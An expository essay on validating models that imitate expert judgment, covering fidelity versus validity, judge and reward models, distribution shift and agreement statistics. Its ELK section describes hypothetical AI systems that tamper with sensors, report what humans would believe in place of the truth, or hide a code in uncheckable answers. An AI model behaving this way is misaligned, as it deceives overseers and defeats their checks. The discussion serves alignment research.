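# Validating models of expert judgment on cases the experts never labeled

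## What an imitator of experts is, and what it can be right about

An imitator of experts is a model trained or prompted to reproduce the judgments of human experts. It may be a short formula, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) or a language model with a page of instructions. People build imitators because expert time is scarce. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of statistical models of experts, describes twelve physicians who spent about 64 working days in total selecting hospital interns. With a model of the physicians' choices, a clerk could have entered the data on all 200 applicants in less than a day. The owner of such a model can run it on thousands of cases that no expert has looked at, but then needs some way to tell whether the results are right.

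### The corn judges

From about 1890, farmers in the American Midwest took their best ears of corn to shows, where judges gave prizes to the ears that seemed likely to produce the largest crop. Wallace and Bressman's *Corn and Corn-Growing* (1923) describes the ideal ear of the central Corn Belt as ten inches long and seven and a half inches around, with eighteen to twenty-two rows of tightly packed kernels.

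In 1917 a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn. According to Armstrong, the experts agreed substantially, and Hughes then built a model of a typical judge. Models of this kind are usually regressions. A regression multiplies each measurement of the ear (length, circumference and so on) by a weight and adds the results. The analyst chooses the weights that bring the total as close as possible to the judge's rating, without using any data from the harvest. The ratings from Hughes's model closely matched the judges' ratings but had only a small correlation with the yield that followed. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation.) Based on the model, one likely reason is that the judges put too much weight on the length of the ear.

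Hughes never reported how accurately the judges predicted yield, so his result does not quite establish that they couldn't predict it. If the model's ratings correlated 0.9 with the judges' and 0.2 with yield, the judges' ratings could correlate with yield anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.6, since the judges may have noticed things that the model's measurements left out.

Field trials provide the stronger evidence against the judges. For ten years the Ohio experiment station bred one strain of corn for long ears and another for short ones, and Wallace and Bressman report that the two yielded almost exactly the same. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, compared the length, weight, row count and other features of seed ears with the crops they produced. Only average circumference had any significant relation to yield, and they concluded that a show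 judge could not pick out high-yielding ears by their outward look. Wallace and Bressman observed that it was fairly easy to learn what corn judges liked, but that no one knew much about how the features of an ear affected yield.

Perry Holden, the Iowa State scientist behind one of the scorecards, drew a different lesson. In *Comment*, a short history of Iowa corn breeding, Marcus recounts that the state's extension service began county field trials to demonstrate the value of Holden's method, but that over the seven years after 1906 the trials cast doubt on it. Holden adjusted the scorecard, but he also blamed the show judges, who in his view often failed to follow it, for what was a fault in the standard itself.

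### Fidelity and validity

Holden's mistake is easy to repeat because we can ask three different questions about any imitator: whether it gives the judgment a particular expert would give, whether it gives the judgment a careful panel of experts would reach, and whether that judgment is correct. Hughes's model copied a typical judge well. It would probably also have copied a panel of the same judges well, since they agreed with one another. But it predicted yield badly.

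Fidelity is how closely the imitator matches what the experts would say about a case. Validity is how closely a judgment, human or imitated, matches the truth or the outcome it is about. Anyone reporting fidelity should say whose judgments the imitator is meant to match, because one expert and a panel can be very different targets. *MKA* (2026) tests AI systems on professional tasks with narrow pass/fail criteria. It reports that pairs of human raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, so copying one rater is nearly the same as copying them all. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals the broader question of which of two pieces of work in their own occupation was better. Two professionals agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when just one of them calls a tie, so a perfect copy of one would often disagree with the other.

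A model can be close to experts in how it ranks work but far from them in the marks it gives. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven language models with human teaching assistants as graders of student projects, on items worth 100 points in total. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, 0.74, but averaged 41 points lower. Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks had a correlation of 0.69 and averaged about 10 points lower than the assistants'. The models worked from a slightly modified rubric, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, these results would lead a teacher to choose one grader for ranking students and another for deciding who passed.

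For yes-or-no judgments, simple arithmetic connects fidelity and validity. Let *f* be the share of cases on which the imitator agrees with the experts, and *v* the share on which the experts are right. The share on which the imitator is right must then lie between |*f* + *v* − 1| and 1 − |*f* − *v*|. If the imitator agrees with the experts on 90% of cases and the experts are right on 70%, the imitator is right on between 60% and 80%. It is right on 60% if every disagreement replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and on 80% if every disagreement corrects a mistake. An imitator can therefore be better than the people it copies, as some regression models of clinicians have been. An imitator with perfect fidelity would be right on exactly 70% of cases, because it would repeat all of the experts' mistakes.

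We cannot learn *v* from agreement among the experts. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose that models learn from experts wherever experts are consistent, but they warn that consistency can also come from shared errors or shared biases. The judges at the corn shows are a clear example. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a medical example, a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe the disease was. The ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived. A model that imitated those ratings perfectly would have been useless for predicting survival, although a regression on the individual features the doctors recorded did predict it.

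Validity also depends on choosing the right outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child abuse hotline whose call workers decide whether a child is at risk. The models in use predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from the home. Many children at risk need some other kind of help, so a worker who correctly sends an investigator to such a child's family appears wrong if judged by removals. When an imitator of the workers disagrees with the recorded outcome, the imitator may better indicate whether the child is at risk.

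### Judge models and reward models

Much of the current interest in imitators comes from the grading of AI systems. These systems are built with machine learning, in which training adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit a set of examples well. A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text. Its user can steer it with written instructions, called a prompt, without further training.

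A judge model is a language model that grades text or other outputs in place of human raters. Usually, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes, the user prompts the model with criteria or a rubric and then supplies the output to grade. Judge models are appealing because they save expert time. In *GDPval*, one comparison took a professional more than an hour on average, and the main results rest on nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time for every AI model tested. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also trained a grading model to make the comparisons as professionals would, though they do not consider it a full substitute.

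A reward model is trained on human preferences to score outputs. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the answer they picked usually gets the higher score. Developers usually then use the reward model to train a second model to write answers that score highly, so errors in the scoring pass into the second model. If people preferred long answers regardless of content, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores, and the second model will learn to write at length. Similarly, a breeder who chose seed by the judges' formula would have ended up with long ears but no more corn.

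Researchers mostly justify using judge models by showing that the models' scores correlate with human scores. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that the human scores may not be valid themselves. They also found that studies often ask the model and the human raters different questions. In one widely used collection of text summaries, human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies asked judge models to score one summary at a time, from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, and some changed or dropped the definition of fluency. These differences make a correlation between the two sets of scores hard to interpret, even as a measure of the model's fidelity to the human raters.

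### Why a case has no label

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to an example. Labeled cases are those the experts have judged, and target cases are those where the imitator is used but no expert has given a judgment. Anyone can measure fidelity on labeled cases by withholding some of the experts' answers from training and comparing them with the imitator's. Target cases have no expert answers to compare, so fidelity there means matching what the experts would have said if asked. How much the labeled cases reveal about the target cases depends on why the experts were never asked about the target cases.

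Sometimes an unlabeled case is an ordinary one that was not in the sample. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. A sixty-first firm of the same size, in the same trade and from the same files, would have no label only because the officers had to stop somewhere. If the 60 firms were picked at random, they represent the rest fairly. But the cases experts see are often not a random selection. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the physician a patient sees depends on location, insurance and work schedules, and that hotline workers on night shifts may take very different calls from their colleagues. A case that seems to have been left out by chance can therefore differ from the ones the experts judged.

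Other cases differ in kind from the labeled ones. Developers train some medical imaging tools to predict radiologists' diagnoses. Suppose all the labeled scans for one such tool came from adults, and a hospital then uses it on children, whose scans radiologists can also read. This systematic difference between the labeled cases and the target cases is called distribution shift.

Distribution shift can damage fidelity and validity separately, and the corn shows give an example of each. Judges came to prefer rough corn around 1900, but from 1920 those in Illinois favored smooth corn, so a model fitted to the older Illinois prizes would no longer have matched the judges. The traits that predicted yield also varied with local conditions, regardless of what judges preferred. Wallace and Bressman gave hard, shiny kernels 5 points out of 100 on a scorecard meant to predict yield, but advised 15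 or 20 points where root rot was serious. On the rich bottom lands of central and southern Indiana, rough and somewhat starchy corn seemed to yield more. A formula could therefore keep matching an Iowa judge exactly and still give worse advice in another state.

Armstrong discusses an extreme form, which he calls "broken leg" cues, a phrase from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A model that predicts horse races from past results has no information about a leg that broke this morning, but anyone at the track can see it. Armstrong thought such changes would obviously hurt models of experts, but added that no researchers had found the problem to be serious. He was writing in 2001 about small regressions, mostly tested on cases much like the ones used to build them.

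Finally, a case may have no label because it is too hard for the experts. An AI system may produce a long proof or a large program that the available experts cannot check in the time they have, or cannot follow at all. Paying for more labels would yield only guesses, and a perfect imitator would reproduce them. Difficulty can increase gradually. In *GDPval*, professionals agreed with each other most on the work of weaker AI models, which graders could more easily tell apart from a human professional's work. They also agreed most with the grading model on that work. The grading model, itself built on an OpenAI model, also matched the professionals less well on the output of capable OpenAI models.

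Real collections of target cases usually include all of these types, and the cases aren't marked by type. A hard case is often also unfamiliar.

### The main checks

Four checks recur across the fields that use imitators. The expert-disagreement baseline is the rate at which experts agree with one another, and it is the standard for an imitator's agreement with them. In *GDPval*, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and the imitator agreed with them 66% of the time. In a spot-check audit, experts label a random sample of target cases after the imitator has judged them. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two security researchers labeled 50 findings without seeing the judge model's verdicts, and the verdicts matched their labels on 48. Delayed ground truth is an outcome, such as a harvest or a loan default, that shows weeks or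 years later whether a judgment was right. A consistency test checks whether judgments on related cases fit together as the true answers must. For example, a judge model that picks one essay over another should pick the same essay when their order is reversed.

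## Theory: what labeled cases can show about unlabeled ones

Developers usually measure an imitator's fidelity on a held-out set, the labeled cases they kept out of training. If the target cases come from the same source and were selected in the same way, this also fairly estimates fidelity on the target cases, and a larger set makes the estimate more precise. If the target cases differ, enlarging the held-out set only improves the estimate of fidelity on cases like the labeled ones.

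### Two imitators with the same test score

The hospital in the earlier example uses an imitator on children's scans, but all the labeled scans came from adults. For any imitator that answers yes or no, we can build a twin that gives the same answer on every adult's scan and the opposite answer on every child's. The two get the same score on any held-out set of adult scans, however large. On each child's scan, exactly one of them matches the radiologists, so if the original matches on 90% of children's scans, the twin matches on 10%. We cannot tell from the labels which of the two we have.

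Nobody would build the twin on purpose, which is a good reason to expect more of the original. That reason rests on the assumption that whatever the imitator learned from adults carries over to children, not on the labels.

Unlabeled scans from children would show which inputs occur, but not the right answers to them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target cases can't be worked out without some assumption that settles how often each answer is right for each input. This holds even for someone who knows everything about the labeled cases and exactly how common each input is among the target cases.

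Two reasonable assumptions can give quite different results. Suppose an imitator answers "ill" whenever a scan shows a shadow, and suppose for simplicity that the labels are correct. Of 100 labeled scans, 50 come from ill patients, and 45 of those show a shadow. The other 50 come from healthy patients, and 15 of those show one. The imitator is right on 45 ill patients and 35 healthy ones, or 80% of the scans. At another hospital, 36 of every 100 scans show a shadow, and no one has labeled any of that hospital's scans.

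Perhaps patients with a shadow are equally likely to be ill at both hospitals, as are patients without one, so that three in four with a shadow are ill and one in eight without. The imitator is then right on 27 of the 36 scans with a shadow and 56 of the 64 without, or 83% overall. Or perhaps ill and healthy patients have shadows at the same rates at both hospitals, but the disease is rarer at the new one. If 10 patients in 100 are ill there, 9 of them will have a shadow, as will 27 of the 90 healthy patients, so 36 scans will again show one. The imitator is then right on 9 ill patients and 63 healthy ones, or 72% overall.

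Both accounts fit all the data, and a million more unlabeled scans would only confirm the 36% figure. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift. That includes methods based on a model's own confidence.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for classifiers that return several plausible answers when unsure. Returning every possible answer is always safe but useless, so the size of the sets matters. Two target populations can look identical without target labels yet need different sets of answers. A rule that is reliable for both must therefore return needlessly large sets for one of them.

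### A bound from overlap

Often the labeled cases resemble some of the target cases but not the rest. Let *s* be the share of target cases that lie outside the overlap, meaning that cases of their kind never occur among the labeled ones. Let *a* be the imitator's accuracy on the target cases inside the overlap, and *u* its accuracy on those outside. Then

target accuracy = (1 − *s*)*a* + *su*.

The labeled cases contain no information about *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two values gives

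(1 − *s*)*a* ≤ target accuracy ≤ (1 − *s*)*a* + *s*.

If the imitator is right on 90% of cases inside the overlap and 30% of target cases lie outside it, target accuracy is between 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.63 + 0.3 = 0.93. The width of this range always equals *s*, the share of target cases outside the overlap, so more labels of the same kinds would not narrow it.

If we assume that the imitator does at least as well as a coin toss on unfamiliar cases, the lower limit rises to 0.78. But this assumption can fail, because a rule that favored smooth corn, for example, could have done worse than a coin toss on the Indiana bottom lands, where rough corn seemed to yield more.

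When the labels are experts' judgments, the range is for fidelity, and the range for validity can be much wider. Suppose fidelity on the target cases is between 63% and 93%, and the experts would be right on 70% of those cases. By the earlier arithmetic for yes-or-no judgments, the imitator could be right on anywhere from 33% of the cases (if fidelity is 63%) to 100% (if fidelity is 70%).

### Covariate shift and reweighting

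The most common assumption linking labeled and target cases is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same (or, where an input can have different answers, the chance of each answer does). In the example of the two hospitals, this means that a shadow indicates the same thing at both. The alternative assumption, label shift, is that the disease looks the same but becomes more or less common.

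The overlap bound already relies on covariate shift. We want the accuracy *a* on target cases, and labeled cases can reveal it only if similar cases have the same right answers in both groups. Even then the mix of cases may differ, so the plain average over the labeled cases can mislead. Reweighting corrects the mix. Each labeled case *x* gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = (how common *x* is among target cases) / (how common *x* is among labeled cases),

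and the estimate of target accuracy is the sum of the weights of the cases the imitator got right, divided by the number of labeled cases.

At the first hospital 60% of scans showed a shadow, and at the new one 36% do, so each labeled scan with a shadow gets a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6, and each one without gets 0.64/0.40 = 1.6. The imitator was right on 45 scans with a shadow and 35 without, which gives 45 × 0.6 + 35 × 1.6 = 83 out of 100, the same 83% as before. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes the general result that the reweighted estimate is right on average under covariate shift if the weights are correct.

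Whether covariate shift holds depends on which inputs are used. Adding inputs makes the assumption more plausible but reduces the overlap between labeled and unlabeled cases. For example, an ear of corn with hard, shiny kernels deserved more points where root rot was serious, so the assumption fails if the inputs are only measurements of the ear. Adding the diseases on each farm to the inputs can fix this. But if all the labeled ears came from healthy farms, every ear from a farm with root rot then falls outside the overlap.

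In practice someone also has to estimate the weights, which can make a guarantee much harder to obtain. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, consider an operator who promises to answer at least a certain share of questions automatically and to keep the error rate on those answers below a limit. Their procedure either certifies that the system can keep both promises on the target questions or refuses to. Across 1,024 simulated settings, it issued 583 certificates with exact weights and 8 with estimated ones, none of them wrong. In a test on real data, with labeled questions from one collection and target questions about news articles, it refused.

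### When labels are scarce where target cases are common

Reweighting needs some labeled cases of every kind found among the target cases. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that the estimates vary widely when some kinds are very rare among the labeled cases, and that the method fails when some kinds are missing entirely.

Suppose half of the target cases are children's scans, but only 10 of the 1,000 labeled scans are. Each labeled child's scan then gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and those ten scans account for half of the estimate. If the imitator is right about 80% of the time, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 6 points. It would be about 1.3 points if the 1,000 labeled scans had the same mix as the target cases.

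Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give a general lower limit on this error, which they call the coverage-limited bound. Choose any group of cases. Let *α* be the group's share of the target cases, *β* its share of the labeled cases and *n* the number of labeled cases. For any estimate that works by reweighting,

standard error ≥ (*α*/√*β*) × √(1 + *χ*²) × *σ*/√*n*.

The factor *α*/√*β* is the penalty for having few labels where the target cases are. *χ*² measures how much the mix of cases within the group differs between labeled and target cases, and is 0 if the mixes match. The last factor is ordinary sampling error. In it, *σ* is the smallest amount by which outcomes vary by chance for any kind of case in the group. For the children's scans, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.01 and *σ* is 0.4. If *χ*² is 0, the limit is 5 × 0.4/√1,000, or 6.3 points.

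The hospital would need 40,000 labels drawn in the same way to bring the limit down to one point. Only about 400 of those would be for children's scans, so labeling 400 children's scans directly would lower the limit nearly as much. The limit grows without bound as *β* approaches zero. When *β* is zero, reweighting can't give an estimate for the group, and only the overlap bound is left, with *s* equal to *α*.

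The effective sample size, a common check on reweighting, can miss this problem. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate, so it is low when a few cases dominate. Landesberg and Narayan took one language model's answers to 4,961 prompts and reweighted their scores to estimate how other models would score. They used GPT-5 in place of human experts. For the three models that really differed from the original, the effective sample size was under 1% of the actual sample. A technique for evening out the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates still ordered only 47% of pairs of models correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

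Evening out the weights had not added any answers like those the other models write. For each model, the researchers marked out a region containing 90% of its own answers, and only 19% to 49% of the original model's answers fell inside it. The weights were also unreliable. Before any correction, the effective sample size for an exact copy of the original model was 26%, when it should have been 100%. Landesberg and Narayan did much better by collecting new answers from each model and scoring them with a judge model, whose calibration they audited with fresh labels.

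### Cases that people cannot judge

A radiologist who has only labeled adults' scans can still read a child's, so the hospital can buy the missing labels. Validation is harder when the experts would get the target cases wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem, now widely known as ELK. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, which researches how to make powerful AI systems safe.

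Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. The system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. A plan too complicated for people to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video would look just as good. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the video correctly. They would like to train a reporter, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

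The labels for this training come from simple cases, in which people can tell what happened. At least two very different reporters would fit them perfectly:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms and reports it.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers wherever people judge correctly. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that no one could spot, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

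The human simulator is an imitator with perfect fidelity. The direct translator has as much validity as the predictor's information allows. Developers choose training cases that people judge correctly, and on those cases fidelity and validity are the same. Any mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, which reproduces them. Having the same people label harder cases would favor it even more, because anyone fooled by the video would mark the human simulator's answer right and the direct translator's wrong.

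*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an online post, argues that the human simulator reasons its way to an answer much as a person would, without consulting the predictor, and that it is a misunderstanding to see it as a flatterer. If the predictor represents the world in concepts very unlike ours, translating them could be so complicated that training finds this kind of reasoning first.

### When rewarding true answers produces honest ones

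In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for facts about the world, an AI system's decisions and the score it receives in training, with arrows showing which nodes influence which others. In one example, an AI system reads a piece of code and answers whether it is correct. An engineer also reads and judges the code, and the system scores a point if their answers match.

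They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. If a soccer referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, the referee will sometimes make an honest call that is false.

Their positive result is that for a sufficiently capable system, honest answers and truthful answers can be exactly the same. Developers who reward true answers are then also rewarding honesty. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one score, under several conditions:

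- What the system observes must settle the true answer with certainty. A system that could at best be 95% sure whether some code is correct does not qualify.
- The system must come close to the best possible score under every relevant change in its environment, not just on the training cases.
- The best way of answering must depend on how the environment behaves.
- The answer must not affect anything in the world that in turn affects the score.
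- The system and its developers must describe the world with the same set of variables. This rules out the predictor with alien concepts.

This result helps only where someone can recognize true answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will reproduce the evaluator's verdicts, mistakes included. They also consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other cases. In that case, if the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that do equally well in training, it may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator.

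The proof resembles the argument about the imitator and its twin. Matching the truth and matching the evaluator earn the same score on every training case, so a system built to match the evaluator everywhere would get a perfect score in training. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce such a system. It is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not rule out training methods that favor one reporter over another for some reason besides its answers, such as its internal structure.

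### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues had already looked for such reasons with a kind of game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would still produce a bad reporter.

One proposal was to penalize complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. The breaker replies that the dictionary has to grow with the predictor, while the model of a person stays the same size, so the human simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough.

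In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to submit proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, for a total of $274,000 including honorable mentions. The prizes went to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples the center had listed until then, but the center had a further counterexample for each of the main families of proposals.

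One winning idea was to require continuity. A robber might slide a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until the movement fits between two frames of video. The human simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the room has changed, while the direct translator's answer stays the same. Training could penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its information as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the internal state but greatly changes the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

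Other prize-winning proposals met similar replies:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI system, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state | The reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions that people cannot check |
| Penalize a reporter for using many parts of the predictor | Working out what a person will believe may take fewer parts than working out what is true |
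| Compress the predictor's state so that it can answer questions but not reveal what a person would see | The compression step could itself simulate a person |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor may start to work in a new way, and simulating a person may be the easiest way to cover the new part |
| Use the reporter to make hypothetical changes inside the predictor, and have people check whether the consequences are plausible | The reporter could detect the change and simulate what a person would expect to follow |

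These counterexamples are hypothetical, and many assume that simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor. The center rejects a method once it finds one plausible case where the method fails, because it wants methods that will still work on systems far more capable than people. A method that fails this standard might still produce an honest reporter in the models people build, but only experiments can show whether it does.

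## Comparing the imitator with disagreement among experts

When experts disagree, no imitator can agree with all of them, so a fidelity score means little until we know how well the experts agree. For example, the *GDPval* grading model's 66% agreement with professionals looks poor alone but fairly good beside the professionals' 71% agreement with one another. Researchers often use such comparisons to argue that a model can stand in for an expert, but the argument holds only if chance does not inflate the measure of agreement.

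### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two examiners each pass 90% of candidates and agree on 90% of them. If each had passed candidates at random at that rate, they would both have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of candidates and both failed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would have agreed on 82%.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

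*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For the two examiners, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. An imitator that passed everyone would also agree with each examiner on 90% of candidates, but its kappa would be 0.

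Lopsided labels of this kind are common. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined text summaries that people had rated on four qualities. On one quality, consistency, the raters gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small language model, also gave mostly top marks, so it matched the raters on consistency far better than stronger models did. But across all four qualities, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs.

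Kappa corrects for lopsided labels, but it also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose two examiners each judge 95% of candidates correctly, whether the candidate deserves to pass or fail, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of candidates whatever the mix, but their kappa is 0.81 if half the candidates deserve to fail and 0.61 if only one in ten does. An imitator's kappa can therefore differ between the labeled cases and the target cases even if it judges each kind of case equally well in both.

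### The alternative annotator test

Kappa does not tell a researcher how much agreement is enough. Calderon and colleagues designed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a language model can replace human annotators, the people who label data. At least three annotators label the same random sample of items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
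2. On each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the annotator left out.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, *ε* (epsilon), from the annotator's figure. The model beats the annotator if its own figure is higher than the result by a statistically significant margin.
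5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a stricter standard of significance to allow for the repeated testing. The share of annotators the model beats is its winning rate, and it passes if the winning rate is at least one half.

The allowance reflects the money and effort the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, people recruited online for small tasks. The model therefore has the lowest bar to meet when it is compared with experts, whose judgment costs the most.

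Suppose three radiologists label 100 scans, and we compare the model with one of them, Dr. Adams, by how well each matches the other two. The model does better on 15 scans, Adams does better on 20, and they tie on the rest. The model therefore does at least as well as Adams on 80% of scans, and Adams does at least as well as the model on 85%. The test subtracts an allowance from Adams's 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model's 80% has to exceed 65%, and the margin is large enough for the model to win. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to exceed 75%, and on 100 scans that margin could easily be due to chance. The model can therefore count as the better choice even when Adams does better on more scans.

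Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all since superseded, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The results depended heavily on the allowance. When they examined four models more closely, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05.

Models with similar correlations could get opposite results. On images of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none, although their scores correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.73 and 0.67. Results also varied by feature. Every model tested passed on color, such as the number of colors in a lesion, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A doctor who relied on a model's overall pass could be using it for the features it judges badly.

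The test measures how closely a model matches a panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score. A model that corrects the majority's mistake scores lower on that item. A model can also pass because the annotators are poor. In simulations with very unreliable annotators, a much more reliable model could pass even with no allowance. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and to use a smaller allowance when agreement is low.

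### Agreeing with experts more than they agree with one another

*Discrepancy Ratio* (Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues, 2020) presented an earlier measure of this kind for medical imaging. It compares a model's disagreement with human annotators to the annotators' disagreement with one another. For yes-or-no labels, the formula needs only summary statistics, so a hospital could apply it without each doctor's individual answers. On two imaging tasks, the paper's models did better by this measure than both the average annotator and the best expert in the data.

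A model trained on experts can agree with them more often than they agree with each other, because averaging their judgments removes some of their mistakes. Suppose three radiologists are each right on 80% of scans and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of scans. An imitator that always gives the majority's answer agrees with each of them on 84% and is right on about 90%, so in this example higher agreement goes with higher validity.

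But a model that was right on every scan would agree with each radiologist on only 80% of scans, less often than the imitator of the majority would. The gain from averaging also depends on the radiologists making independent mistakes. If all three made the same mistakes, the majority would be right on 80% of scans, the same as each radiologist alone. Experts who learned from the same textbooks, or from the same corn scorecard, are likely to share some mistakes.

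### When several answers are defensible

So far we have assumed that each case has one right answer and that experts who disagree have made mistakes. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), a Google DeepMind study of dermatology, distinguishes disagreement caused by unreliable labeling from disagreement caused by a lack of information in the case itself. A dermatologist would usually ask the patient questions or order tests, but an annotator who has only a photograph may have to list several possible conditions. Adding annotators can average out careless labels but can't supply the missing information. The abstract of a Warwick Business School talk, *Model Evaluations under Uncertain Ground Truth*, argues that ignoring this uncertainty makes estimates of a model's performance too optimistic.

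Often the criteria are unclear too. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which a rater could reasonably accept more than one answer. In most studies, raters must pick one answer, and researchers then combine the picks, usually by majority, into a gold label that they treat as correct.

Suppose 100 people rate whether an online comment is toxic, and 70 choose "no" and 30 choose "yes". If all 70 think the comment is plainly harmless, only 30 people would accept the label "toxic". But if 40 of the 70 think either answer is reasonable and chose "no" only because they had to pick one, 70 people would accept it. A moderator who wants to remove any comment that at least half of people would accept as toxic needs to distinguish these two cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't do this, even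 if raters never make careless errors, unless the options cover every combination of answers a rater might accept. Here, adding a "maybe" option for people who would accept both answers would be enough.

Forced choices can also make the wrong judge model look best, because measured agreement partly reflects how people and models break ties. Suppose the raters lean toward "no" when both answers seem acceptable. A judge model that accepts exactly the same answers as the raters, but leans toward "yes" in those cases, will often miss the gold label. A model that is worse at identifying toxic comments, but leans toward "no" as the raters do, can match the gold label more often.

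To see how much this could matter, Guerdan and colleagues compared five judge models on a large collection of online comments. The raters had made forced choices, and one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knows how many raters who picked that option would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several values for that number. The table shows the share of comments that a judge model and the raters would agree to allow or remove under the moderator's rule of one half.

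| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge model chosen by gold labels | Best judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 61% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
| 20% | 68% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 68% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
| 30% | 55% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 84% (Mistral Small) |
| 40% | 42% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 100% (Mistral Small) |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores best against the gold labels in every row, because the forced choices don't change between rows. Mistral Small is a terrible choice if no rater was torn, because it would then make the raters' decision on only 6% of comments, but it is the best choice if 30% or more were torn. More ratings of the same kind would not show which model to use. To find out, the researchers would have to ask some raters which answers they consider reasonable.

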